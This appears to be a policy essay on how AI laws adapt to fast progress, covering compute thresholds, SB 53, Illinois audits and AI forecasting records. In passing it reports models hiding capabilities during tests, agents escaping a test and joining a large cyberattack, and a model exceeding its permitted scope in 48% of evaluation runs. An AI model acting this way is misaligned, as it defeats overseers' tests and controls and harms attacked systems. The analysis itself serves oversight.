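As developers use more computing power to train AI, ordinary models cross a fixed compute threshold. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites an Austrian regulator's estimate that Meta's Llama-3-405B, a model anyone can download, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold in the coming months. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies.

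More efficient algorithms cause the opposite problem, because they can make a model below the threshold dangerous. Raising the threshold reduces the number of harmless models above it but increases the number of dangerous ones below it.

Suppose the first model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus takes 10²⁶ operations to train. If efficiency doubles every year, a smaller company could train an equally capable model two years later with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. By then, the best models might use 10²⁷. If the Commission had raised its threshold to 10²⁶ to keep up with them, the automatic rule would not cover the smaller company's model, even though that model could do as much harm as the first.

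A threshold that "reflects the state of the art" tracks the leading models, but the virus is equally dangerous no matter which company's model leads. The Commission could still designate the smaller company's model, but someone would have to notice it first. The February headline from LexisNexis lists "systemic-risk criteria" among the work that the Commission had made a lower priority. If those are the criteria for designation, the Commission was giving less attention to the part of the law that could cover such a model.

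### California's yearly advice

California's SB 53 uses a higher threshold, 10²⁶ operations, and gives no agency the power to change it. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must review recent evidence every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the Legislature. This keeps the decision with elected politicians, but they can ignore the advice.

The yearly review is also narrow. In the text that AGORA reproduces, it covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not the definition of a critical safety incident, which would probably have excluded the Hugging Face attack. The department must also recommend definitions that keep the law focused on the frontier. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier might one day pose a catastrophic risk and that it might need another law for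 them.

SB 53 directs the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can check and that let developers know before training whether the law will apply to them. Training compute meets these criteria much better than dangerous capabilities do, so the criteria favour a measure that companies can plan around over one that is closer to the harm.

### Duties that depend on what a model can do

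A *capability trigger* starts a duty when a model passes a test. For example, a government might require a company to improve its security once its model can break into a well-defended network without help. Developers test each new model, and the duty takes effect when one first succeeds. Legislators don't have to predict when that will happen or how much compute it will take.

They do have to choose the right capability and a test that detects it. A test for hacking might miss agents' ability to organise one another. A model might also score below its true ability, either because the testers gave it poor tools or because it was hiding what it could do.

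SB 53 contains a weak version of this idea. Large developers must publish the thresholds they choose for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, along with the precautions they take. A company can loosen a threshold whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. That makes this one of the quickest rules to change, but the company that can loosen the rule also benefits from loosening it. Amodei wanted an agency to set the thresholds instead, which would remove that conflict of interest but require an agency that can keep up with AI.

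### Auditors in Illinois

Illinois adds an outside check with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026. The law applies to frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must hire an independent auditor every year (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Audits begin in 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)).

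Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes an auditor who checks whether the company complies with the law's requirements for a safety framework. The company writes the framework and must review it at least once a year, so its rules can change without a new law. But an audit of compliance may not reveal that the rules are poor. A company with lenient thresholds could follow them exactly and get a good report. The public would see only a summary and a redacted version, which Carahsoft says must appear within 30 days.

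Illinois also shows how fast an ordinary law can move. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), senators revived the bill on 7 May 2026 after it had been idle for over a year. The House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May, and it had cleared both chambers by 29 May. The bill went from revival to signature in two months, less time than the EU might need to change one number by delegated act. But legislators can't count on a unanimous vote, especially for a rule that would cost companies more.

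### Private evaluators in California

Alternatively, the government could license private evaluators and let them develop the tests. It would decide what an evaluator must be able to do, let several organisations compete to do it, and remove those that do it badly. The evaluators could then change the tests whenever they found improvements. This approach suits a government with little expertise, though it still needs enough to tell a good evaluator from a bad one.

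California passed two laws of this kind in September 2026, but neither goes that far. SB 813 requires a state agency to publish criteria for *independent verification organisations* by 1 January 2028 and to revise them regularly as the technology changes. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to use one. An earlier version would have created a commission to write safety standards, including some stricter than the law requires, according to a California Assembly analysis. The final law has no commission.

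The other law, AB 1405, binds auditors but not developers. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law must first join a state registry. Together, the two laws regulate who may call themselves an evaluator more than they regulate AI. Developers may still have a reason to hire an evaluator, because SB 813 makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence in lawsuits over harm from AI.

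Both laws address Karpf's question about who pays the evaluators. SB 813 lets the assessed company pay the market rate but doesn't let the fee depend on the result. An evaluator therefore can't earn a higher fee for a favorable result, but it still has a reason to be lenient, since it may not be hired again if it is too strict. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the mortgage securities the banks had created and could take their business to another agency.

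California also weakened its rule on auditors taking jobs at companies they audit. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version, as summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they take part in the audit. It also bars audits by anyone with an interest likely to impair their independence.

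### The cost of waiting

Suppose a law takes two years to amend, and some measure of AI capability doubles every four months. Two years contain six doublings, so by the time the amendment takes effect, the measure has grown by a factor of 2⁶ = 64. In general, over a delay of *t* months it grows by

2^(*t*/4)

A law written for models that can complete one-hour tasks would still be in force when models could complete 64-hour tasks, or about eight working days of work. Danger need not grow in proportion to task length, since the newer models might be no more dangerous, or they might have gained the one ability the law was meant to control.

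The table applies this growth rate to the waiting periods in several laws.

| Procedure | Wait | Growth during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Company notifies the EU about a model | 2 weeks | 8% |
| Parliament and the Council consider a delegated act | 3 to 6 months | 1.7 to 2.8 times |
| SB 53 review or Illinois audit | 1 year | 8 times |
| Two-year amendment cycle | 2 years | 64 times |
| General review of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | 4 years | 4,096 times |

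These waits don't include the time officials need to notice a problem and agree on a response. For the EU's threshold, that time has been much longer than the three months allowed for objections.

A legislature can compensate for a delay by acting early. If it thinks that models become dangerous when they can do 64 hours' work, and it will need two years to respond, it should start when they can do one hour's work. But it will regulate many harmless models, and it has to predict the growth rate. If AI research speeds up and the doubling time falls from four months to two, models will reach 64 hours after one year, when the legislature is only halfway through its response.

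A capability trigger reduces this problem because the duty is already in the law. With monthly tests, the measure would grow by only about 19% between tests. Legislators would still need to amend the law if they had chosen the wrong capability.

### Laws with an expiry date

A *sunset clause* ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This protects against an overly pessimistic forecast, because a rule that nobody wants any more expires without having to be repealed. A *review clause*, like those in the AI Act, only requires someone to report on how the law is working.

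The weakness of a sunset clause is that a law can expire for reasons unrelated to whether it works. Congress let a ban on assault weapons lapse in 2004 after ten years, but repeatedly renewed temporary surveillance powers it had passed in 2001. Both outcomes depended heavily on the politics at the time.

The president's veto makes it especially important whether a federal AI law expires or continues by default. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, points out that a bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and that overriding a veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. A president who opposed AI regulation could end a law with a sunset clause by vetoing its renewal. If the law had no expiry date, a president could use the veto to protect it from repeal by Congress. The EU's delegated powers have a safer default for anyone worried about deadlock, because they continue unless someone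 objects.

### Kolt's "algorithmic preparedness"

In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2023) argues that regulators should prepare for extreme harms from AI that are difficult to predict. AI progress is itself unpredictable, so a larger model can gain a new ability without warning, and new harms can appear just as suddenly. Kolt cites an experiment in which researchers repurposed a drug-discovery tool, and in under six hours it had designed the nerve agent VX and many other known chemical weapons. He doubts that the market will prevent such harms, because they fall on society rather than on the developers.

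Kolt proposes five principles: anticipation, diversification, scalability, experimentation and recalibrating risk. He uses "black swan" more loosely than Taleb does, so anticipation is a less odd response than it seems. One of his examples is COVID, though he acknowledges in a footnote that Taleb doesn't consider it a black swan. Most of the dangers Kolt describes are closer to grey swans.

The other principles are also useful for judging the laws above. Diversification supports using a compute threshold together with designation, since each can cover models that the other misses. Scalability supports duties that grow with a model's abilities, as they could under SB 53, which allows developers to set several tiers of threshold. Experimentation supports letting California and Illinois try different rules instead of overriding both with a single federal law. Recalibrating risk means giving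 enough weight to rare disasters that an official might ignore because none has happened recently.

Kolt complained in 2023 that the draft AI Act mainly targeted immediate risks. The final version partly addresses this with its powers over individual models. His principles are less helpful when they conflict. For example, experimentation conflicts with recalibrating risk if a failed experiment could be a disaster.

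### Legal limits on flexible rules

A legislature can't delegate unlimited power. In the EU, a delegated act can change only non-essential parts of a law. The Commission can use one to change the compute threshold, but not to create a licensing system for frontier models.

In the United States, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) made it riskier for Congress to delegate power to agencies in vague terms. For 40 years, federal courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, but the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a law means. The case was about whether a fisheries agency could make herring boat owners pay for the government observers on their boats when the law didn't clearly allow it. A federal AI law that required outside evaluators but didn't specify who paid for them would be open to a similar lawsuit.

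The ruling still lets Congress explicitly delegate power to agencies. If a law says that an agency may set and revise a compute threshold, judges should check whether the agency stayed within that power and gave good reasons, and leave the number to the agency. Surprises are harder to handle because an agency may have to apply a law written for something else to a development Congress never imagined. The Court had already ruled in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that agencies need clear permission from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political importance, and whether to stop a company from training its next model might well be such a question.

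American legislators therefore need to foresee what powers an agency will need when the event happens, though not the event itself. The department that Sanders and Casar propose would need its powers spelled out in this way. The two rulings concern federal agencies, so they don't directly limit the powers California or Illinois can give their own agencies. SB 53 largely avoids the issue by leaving its thresholds to the Legislature.

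### Capture, favouritism and delay

*Regulatory capture* happens when an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. Flexible rules give companies more chances to capture an agency, because companies can keep lobbying after the law has passed. But companies influence fixed laws too. My Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators amended the audit rules to address concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the group Secure AI and the state's emergency agency. The changes clarified auditors' qualifications and protected confidential information. Legislators also moved the starting date from 2027 to 2028. Auditors may have needed the extra year, so the delay alone isn't evidence of capture.

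EU governments whose countries have their own AI companies are among those asking for a higher threshold. They may be right that the current one is out of date. Bengio, who has no obvious stake in French or German companies, also supported revising it, along with a way for companies to contest their classification. The governments' lobbying is therefore a poor reason to reject the change.

The power to designate individual models also creates a danger of favouritism. During a trade dispute, for instance, the Commission might designate an American model and spare a similar European one. Written criteria, reasons and appeals make this harder. By October 2026, the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, about their safety measures, but had not named the companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*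 (2026). Confidentiality is reasonable before anyone has found a violation, but it makes favouritism easier because outsiders can't check whether the Commission treats similar companies alike.

Details left for later can also arrive late. The AI Act relies on European standards bodies to turn its requirements for high-risk systems into technical standards. The Commission requested these standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, after the EU had postponed the duties partly because the standards weren't ready. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

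Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, insists that the Act can keep pace, pointing to its coverage of a model's whole life cycle and its 60-member scientific panel. The panel could help the Commission notice a problem sooner, but it can't make the Commission act, and it can assess only the evidence it receives.

### Which devices work under all three framings

Compute thresholds and yearly reviews suit the trend framing best. If capabilities grow at a steady rate, officials can predict when a threshold will become outdated and schedule its replacement. Under the feedback framing, a yearly review could miss most of the change, since several generations of models might appear between reviews. Capability triggers are better in that case, especially if they measure how much AI research a model can do and apply to models that a company uses only internally.

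Neither device is enough under the black-swan framing, because the decisive event may involve a capability no one thought to test. Officials also need a way to learn about strange behaviour quickly and the power to respond to a model that doesn't fit any definition written in advance.

Incident reports and access for outside evaluators are useful under all three framings because they show whether a trend is continuing, whether AI research is speeding up and whether something unexpected has happened. SB 53 requires summaries of internal risks every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. That interval is short enough for following a trend, but perhaps too long if AI research is speeding up through a feedback loop.

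The power to act on a single model also works under all three, if it covers models before release. The EU's panel alerts come closest, because the scientists can send one at any time, even if a model hasn't crossed a threshold. But the AI Act probably doesn't cover models still in testing. The power to act on a single model is also the easiest to abuse, so it needs a time limit and a quick appeal. A wrongly designated company that must wait six months for a reassessment could lose its place in the market.

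Wiblin recommends preparing new laws before the next serious incident. He thinks such an incident could make politicians far more willing to act, but that most of those involved would know little about AI and might want to punish the companies. Having a draft ready could save crucial weeks. The safest draft would cover any type of disaster and specify who can stop a model, for how long, and who can reverse the decision.

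## How well AI progress and its harms have been forecast

How much a law should leave open depends on how well people have forecast AI so far. Researchers, companies and officials have published many forecasts for specific dates since 2021, and enough of them now have known outcomes to judge how accurate they were.

### Smooth averages, sudden abilities

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued that language models are predictable on average and surprising in detail, a contrast that much of the debate still uses. The models' average error follows scaling laws so closely that, on a graph with logarithmic scales, the measurements lie almost exactly on a straight line over several orders of magnitude.

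Individual abilities did not follow such a line. OpenAI's GPT-3 came in several sizes, measured in parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion version 8% of the time, and the full 175-billion version 80% of the time. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, which varies much more from day to day than seasonal averages do. Addition is a tiny part of what a model does, so it can improve suddenly while average performance across tasks barely changes.

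"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" also notes that predictability and surprise affect different decisions. Predictable error makes a large model a safer investment, because a company can calculate roughly what its money will buy. Unpredictable abilities make it hard to foresee what will happen after release. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to talk about predictability. Dario Amodei co-wrote the paper, and his 2023 Senate testimony reflected both predictability and surprise.

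OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 describes how staff predicted the model's final average error shortly after training began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The prediction was accurate. Outsiders can't easily repeat the exercise for newer models, because leading companies now publish little about model size or training data.

### Were the sudden abilities real?

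In the 2022 paper "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models", Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of jumps like the one on addition problems. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests.

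Addition shows how this could happen. Suppose a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with probability *q*, independently of the others. A strict marker gives credit only if all three are right, which has probability

*q*³

Scores of 1%, 8% and 80% then correspond to *q* of about 22%, 43% and 93%. The underlying skill has grown fairly steadily even though the score has jumped. Schaeffer and his co-authors found that over 92% of the apparent jumps in one large collection of tests occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. They also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them more strictly.

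This weakens the claim that abilities appear suddenly, but all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and an attacker who gets through three of four locks has not got in. Forecasters should measure partial progress, which can reveal a jump before it happens. They still have to know which ability to measure, and Ganguli and colleagues point out that developers may not know most of what a finished model can do. For example, the makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, adapted GPT-3 for role-play, but players found that they could steer it to any topic.

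An AI system can fail in unexpected places even when its average performance is well measured. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six hypothetical self-driving systems that all perform at 62.5% on average. One does badly mainly on winding roads, so passengers can check the map and decide not to travel. Another fails without any simple pattern, so no one can predict a particular crash.

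### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known forecasts of particular abilities use METR's *time horizon*, which measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. METR times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and gives an AI agent six attempts at each. It then fits a curve to the agent's results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. In simplified form,

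*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *b* is how sharply *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, which is usually much less.

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On its tracker, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Doubling every seven months from there would have given about 8 hours by the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR, in its November update, put Astra and other recent models at about a working week, roughly five times the extrapolated figure.

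METR changed its set of tasks during this period, which accounts for some of the difference. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revised set raised GPT-5's horizon to about three and a half hours. Extending the old trend from there gives a forecast of about 13 hours, which is still far too low. People who expected exponential growth were right, but it was faster than they predicted.

A forecast of slower progress has also done badly so far. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, observed that horizons were growing about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) took up a sizeable share of developers' computing power. Faisal reports that the doubling time in November was about 3.6 months, which is also tenfold a year. The slowdown could still happen by the end of 2027, as predicted.

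These figures are quite imprecise. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours, as the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out. At the recent pace of progress, going from 5 to 66 hours would take more than a year. METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the best models could do nearly every task in the set.

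METR's researchers responded by adding longer tasks and some that require judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The trend is therefore a forecast about tasks whose results a computer can check, and it provides little evidence about other tasks.

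### Tests and real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents working alone succeed at tasks from the company's own research, where performance on tests differs widely from performance on real work. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring the training of a model to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

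METR's formula helps to explain why people draw opposite conclusions from such data. With the middle of each range taken as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the formula gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. At that rate the horizon doubles about every five months, which is close to METR's trend. But the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes, because agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

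This is a rough fit to four numbers, and the 80% results lie well outside their range. But Naam, using more detailed data, also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI, and about nine for Google. He calculates that extrapolations from METR's tests overestimate OpenAI's figure 33-fold, and that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates real task lengths more than 100-fold. A hundredfold gap is about seven doublings, so it would close in a little over two years if AI improved as fast on real work as on the tests. Naam argues, however, that at 80% reliability it improves much more slowly on real work.

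His criticism applies better to readers of the METR chart than to METR, which warned that its tasks were tidier than real jobs. The 80% figure suits economic forecasts better than the 50% figure, because a company that hands work to an agent needs it to be right nearly every time. The 50% figure may understate the danger from attackers who can try repeatedly, since they may need the agent to succeed only once.

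### Cyberattacks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured time horizons for cybersecurity tasks, and had to revise its trend twice within months. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* gave a doubling time of roughly eight months for some tasks. In February 2026 AISI estimated 4.7 months. Then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

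The difference matters for planning defences because the tasks models can complete become 2.8 times as long in a year with a doubling time of eight months, and almost six times as long with one of 4.7 months. AISI had checked whether its February estimate depended on any one model, and leaving one out moved the estimate only between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The check covered only existing models, so it can't show whether later ones will follow the same trend.

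AISI did not present its curve as a prediction. It also doubts whether the two new models mark a faster trend, because they were near the limit of what its test could measure. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview succeeded at all six every time. AISI could measure the models only by limiting how much text they could process on each task.

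Some progress also came between releases. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on small company networks, one of which no model had completed before. A regulator who expects new abilities only when a company announces a new model would miss a change like this.

A less expected ability may have appeared in December 2026. Citing recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, US security agencies joined large technology companies in urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. In *AI #197*, thezvi takes the alarm as a reminder that AI will gain abilities nobody was considering. But he says the situation is still unclear, so it is too early to count it as a surprise or a forecast.

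### Panels and scenarios

People remember forecasters who were right, which makes forecasting look easier than it is. A panel avoids this by recording everyone's answers in advance. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, about half of them specialists and half superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. Superforecasters put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and specialists in AI put it at 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also gave low odds to the scores that models later reached on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

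These misses are less independent than they seem, because someone who underestimates AI progress in general will get all such questions wrong. Still, they are evidence against the idea that forecasters generally exaggerate AI progress. The institute also found no clear link between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of extinction risk, so a good record of forecasting benchmarks is a poor reason to trust anyone's probability of catastrophe, whether high or low.

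*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, erred in the other direction. In early 2026, its authors graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they had expected. For example, they had expected models to score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, but tdko noted in *tdko's Shortform* that models had reached roughly 75%. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's events for December 2027 would happen around May 2029. An error of that size matters more to a company planning its next model than to a legislature that had assumed it had decades.

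The grade may already be out of date. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimates Anthropic's recent speed-up at 1.9 times, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, this is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, and researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. It is harder to establish from METR's redacted report whether AI itself caused the acceleration. But a scenario can evidently overestimate progress on test scores and real tasks while underestimating the pace of research.

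### Forecasts about society

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", has the best reputation of any long AI forecast. More than a year before ChatGPT, he described models that reason in written steps, training runs that cost $100 million and American restrictions on chip exports. He also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into ideological territories, but that prediction was mostly wrong.

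Many others made a similar mistake about elections. In January 2024, a World Economic Forum survey of experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, with elections due in dozens of countries. Kapoor and Narayanan later reviewed 78 uses of AI in elections that WIRED magazine had collected. They found no intent to deceive in about half, and thought people could have produced most of the deceptive material cheaply without AI.

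Kapoor and Narayanan had a stake in that finding, because it supports their view that institutions limit what AI does. A list of known cases also omits undetected manipulation. But the large, visible effect that forecasters had predicted did not appear. They correctly extrapolated AI's ability to produce false content, but they assumed its effects would follow because they mistakenly thought propaganda was limited by the supply of such content. Meanwhile, few people had predicted that chatbots would feed users' delusions.

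### The Hugging Face attack

Whether anyone foresaw the attack of July 2026 depends on whether one means the kind of event, its scale or its date.

People had foreseen this kind of attack, as IST's exercises on loss of control and California's SB 53 show. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the industry, think even this account makes the attack sound too mysterious. They argue in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review that the hacking incidents of 2026 resulted from poor security, and that talk of runaway models shifts responsibility from a company to its product. If they are right, any competent security engineer could have predicted that weak barriers would fail.

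But poor security doesn't explain why hundreds of agents cooperated. There is little sign that anyone predicted the scale, which surprised even Cotra. The standard measurements would not have helped her. METR's time horizon covers only coherent tasks that can't easily be divided among many workers, and it measures how one agent setup performs on them, so it can be accurate without showing what 700 agents can do together.

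Nobody appears to have predicted the month of the attack, though AISI came fairly close. About two months beforehand, it wrote that cyber capabilities were increasingly likely to create tangible risks that British organisations would have to deal with "in the coming months". It added that its tests could not show how these capabilities would work against defended, real-world systems. It did not name a developer's own test as the source of the risks.

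OpenAI could probably have learned more before the attack. Afterward, it built an evaluation of whether a model exceeds its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48% of the time. At that rate, the chance that a model exceeds its scope in at least one of ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.52¹⁰, or more than 99%. A company that had this figure before July should have expected this to happen during a large test, even if it had no idea what the consequences would be.

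Astra scored 0% on the same evaluation, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out a low failure rate. After 100 clean runs, for instance, a true rate of 3% would still be plausible, and a company may run its agents many thousands of times. The evaluation also tests for a fault that OpenAI already knew about.

### Which framing the record favours

The table applies the record to the five things that people try to predict about AI.

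| Object | What forecasters got right | What they got wrong | Framing the record favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | GPT-4's final error, from far smaller models | No comparable public miss | Trend |
| Specific capabilities | Exponential growth in the length of checkable tasks | The rate, and how far tests carry over to real work | Trend, with wide margins |
| Harmful behaviour | Escape from a test, and autonomous cyberattack | Large-scale cooperation, and the agents' purpose | Grey swan in kind, closer to a black swan in scale |
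| Social effects | Little beyond the spread of the technology | Election manipulation, divided internet, delusions | Closest to black swan |
| Timing | Rough periods | Dates, in both directions | None |

The trend framing has the best record, but mainly for quantities that don't measure harm directly. Thezvi reports that OpenAI recently suggested tracking its base models' perplexity, a measure of average error, to help pace frontier development. Although perplexity would be a steady measure of progress, it would be a poor way to predict whether a model will attack anyone.

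Forecasts of AI capabilities that extended a curve did better than the panel that relied on judgement, but progress still outpaced them. An official who uses such a curve should plan for a rate about twice the published one, because METR's and AISI's doubling times both fell by almost half within two years. But Naam's data suggest that an official who reads the curve as a forecast of what AI can do reliably will expect too much too soon.

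The black-swan framing fits the record best on AI's social effects, although the surprises so far aren't quite the kind its supporters usually mean. They include predicted harms that didn't happen as well as harms nobody expected, and society has survived them. None of these surprises shows that a decisive, unforeseeable catastrophe is coming, and a few years without one are weak evidence that it isn't.

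The feedback framing is the hardest to score. Faster progress in 2026 and the way the July attack grew both fit it, but an underestimated trend would also look like acceleration. Sornette claims that such events give warning. Testing that claim would require a warning sign named before the attack and a count of false alarms, and none of the forecasts above included either.

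## Whether AI research feeds on itself, and whether it would give warning

AI can speed up AI research without setting off a runaway process. "The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement" (2026), by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, avoids using the term in its title in a technical sense and instead examines how strong the feedback from AI to AI research is. In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine explain that some people apply the term to any such feedback, while others reserve it for research that needs no people, or for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

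### When a loop runs away

A simple model of the loop tracks how long each doubling of AI capability takes. The first doubling takes *T* months, and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1, growth is steadily exponential, and if *r* is above 1, it slows down. If *r* is below 1, the steps keep shrinking and their total is finite:

*T* + *Tr* + *Tr*² + … = *T* / (1 − *r*)

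If the first doubling takes 12 months and *r* is 0.8, the doublings take 12, 9.6, 7.7 months and so on without end, but never total more than 60 months. In the model, capability therefore passes every finite level within five years. In practice, chips, electricity or data would run short first, so the model describes the approach to some limit but doesn't show where that limit is.

Two opposing forces determine *r*. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* calls them the drag of diminishing returns and the push of self-improvement. If each doubling makes the next one twice as hard but makes research 2.5 times as fast, *r* is 2/2.5, or 0.8, and progress speeds up. If research becomes only 1.5 times as fast, *r* is 1.33 and progress slows, even though AI helps more with every generation. Proof that AI is doing a growing share of the research therefore doesn't show that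 progress will keep accelerating.

### Why the first years look alike

In the first two years of this example, a steady trend that doubles every 10.5 months stays within 6% of the runaway curve at every six-monthly measurement. If each measurement can be off by 20%, nobody could tell the two apart. The table extends the steady trend to later years.

| Month | Doublings so far, runaway loop | Doublings so far, steady trend | Capability of the runaway loop relative to the trend | Months left |
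|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.95 times | 48 |
| 24 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 1.05 times | 36 |
| 36 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 1.7 times | 24 |
| 48 | 7.2 | 4.5 | 6.6 times | 12 |

By the time the gap is too wide to blame on measurement error, much of the time for responding to it has gone.

Real data could also have a third explanation, that the pace rose once and then stayed at the new level. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability and found it in three. Two straight lines fit those three best overall, one for ordinary models and one two to three times steeper for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. But several curves that keep getting steeper also fit individual measures well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

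Forecasters met the same difficulty in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the trend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought it was too early to tell whether AI progress was accelerating, because Mythos was a single data point and Anthropic might have made an unusually large increase in computing power that it couldn't sustain. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* added that Anthropic may tune its models more closely to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its own scores relative to independent ones.

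### From faster coding to faster progress

Much of the public evidence concerns how much work AI does, and each step from there to the pace of progress reduces the figure. Anthropic reported in June that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day, and called this almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity. In a July note, METR (2026) worked out what an eightfold rise would mean for a researcher who used to spend half the day coding. Under a standard economic formula for combining two kinds of work, output rises by

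8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

If AI mostly speeds up unimportant code, the figure drops to between 2.3 and 2.7. It drops further if AI's code is wordier than a person's, or if people now write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before.

When a company's researchers work faster, its overall progress speeds up by a smaller factor. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast makes overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the labour, and progress also depends on computing power for experiments and training.

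Controlled trials would be better evidence than counts of code, but they have become hard to run. METR found in early 2025 that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. In its February 2026 update, some of the same developers took 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true gain could be much higher, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI tend to drop out of the experiment.

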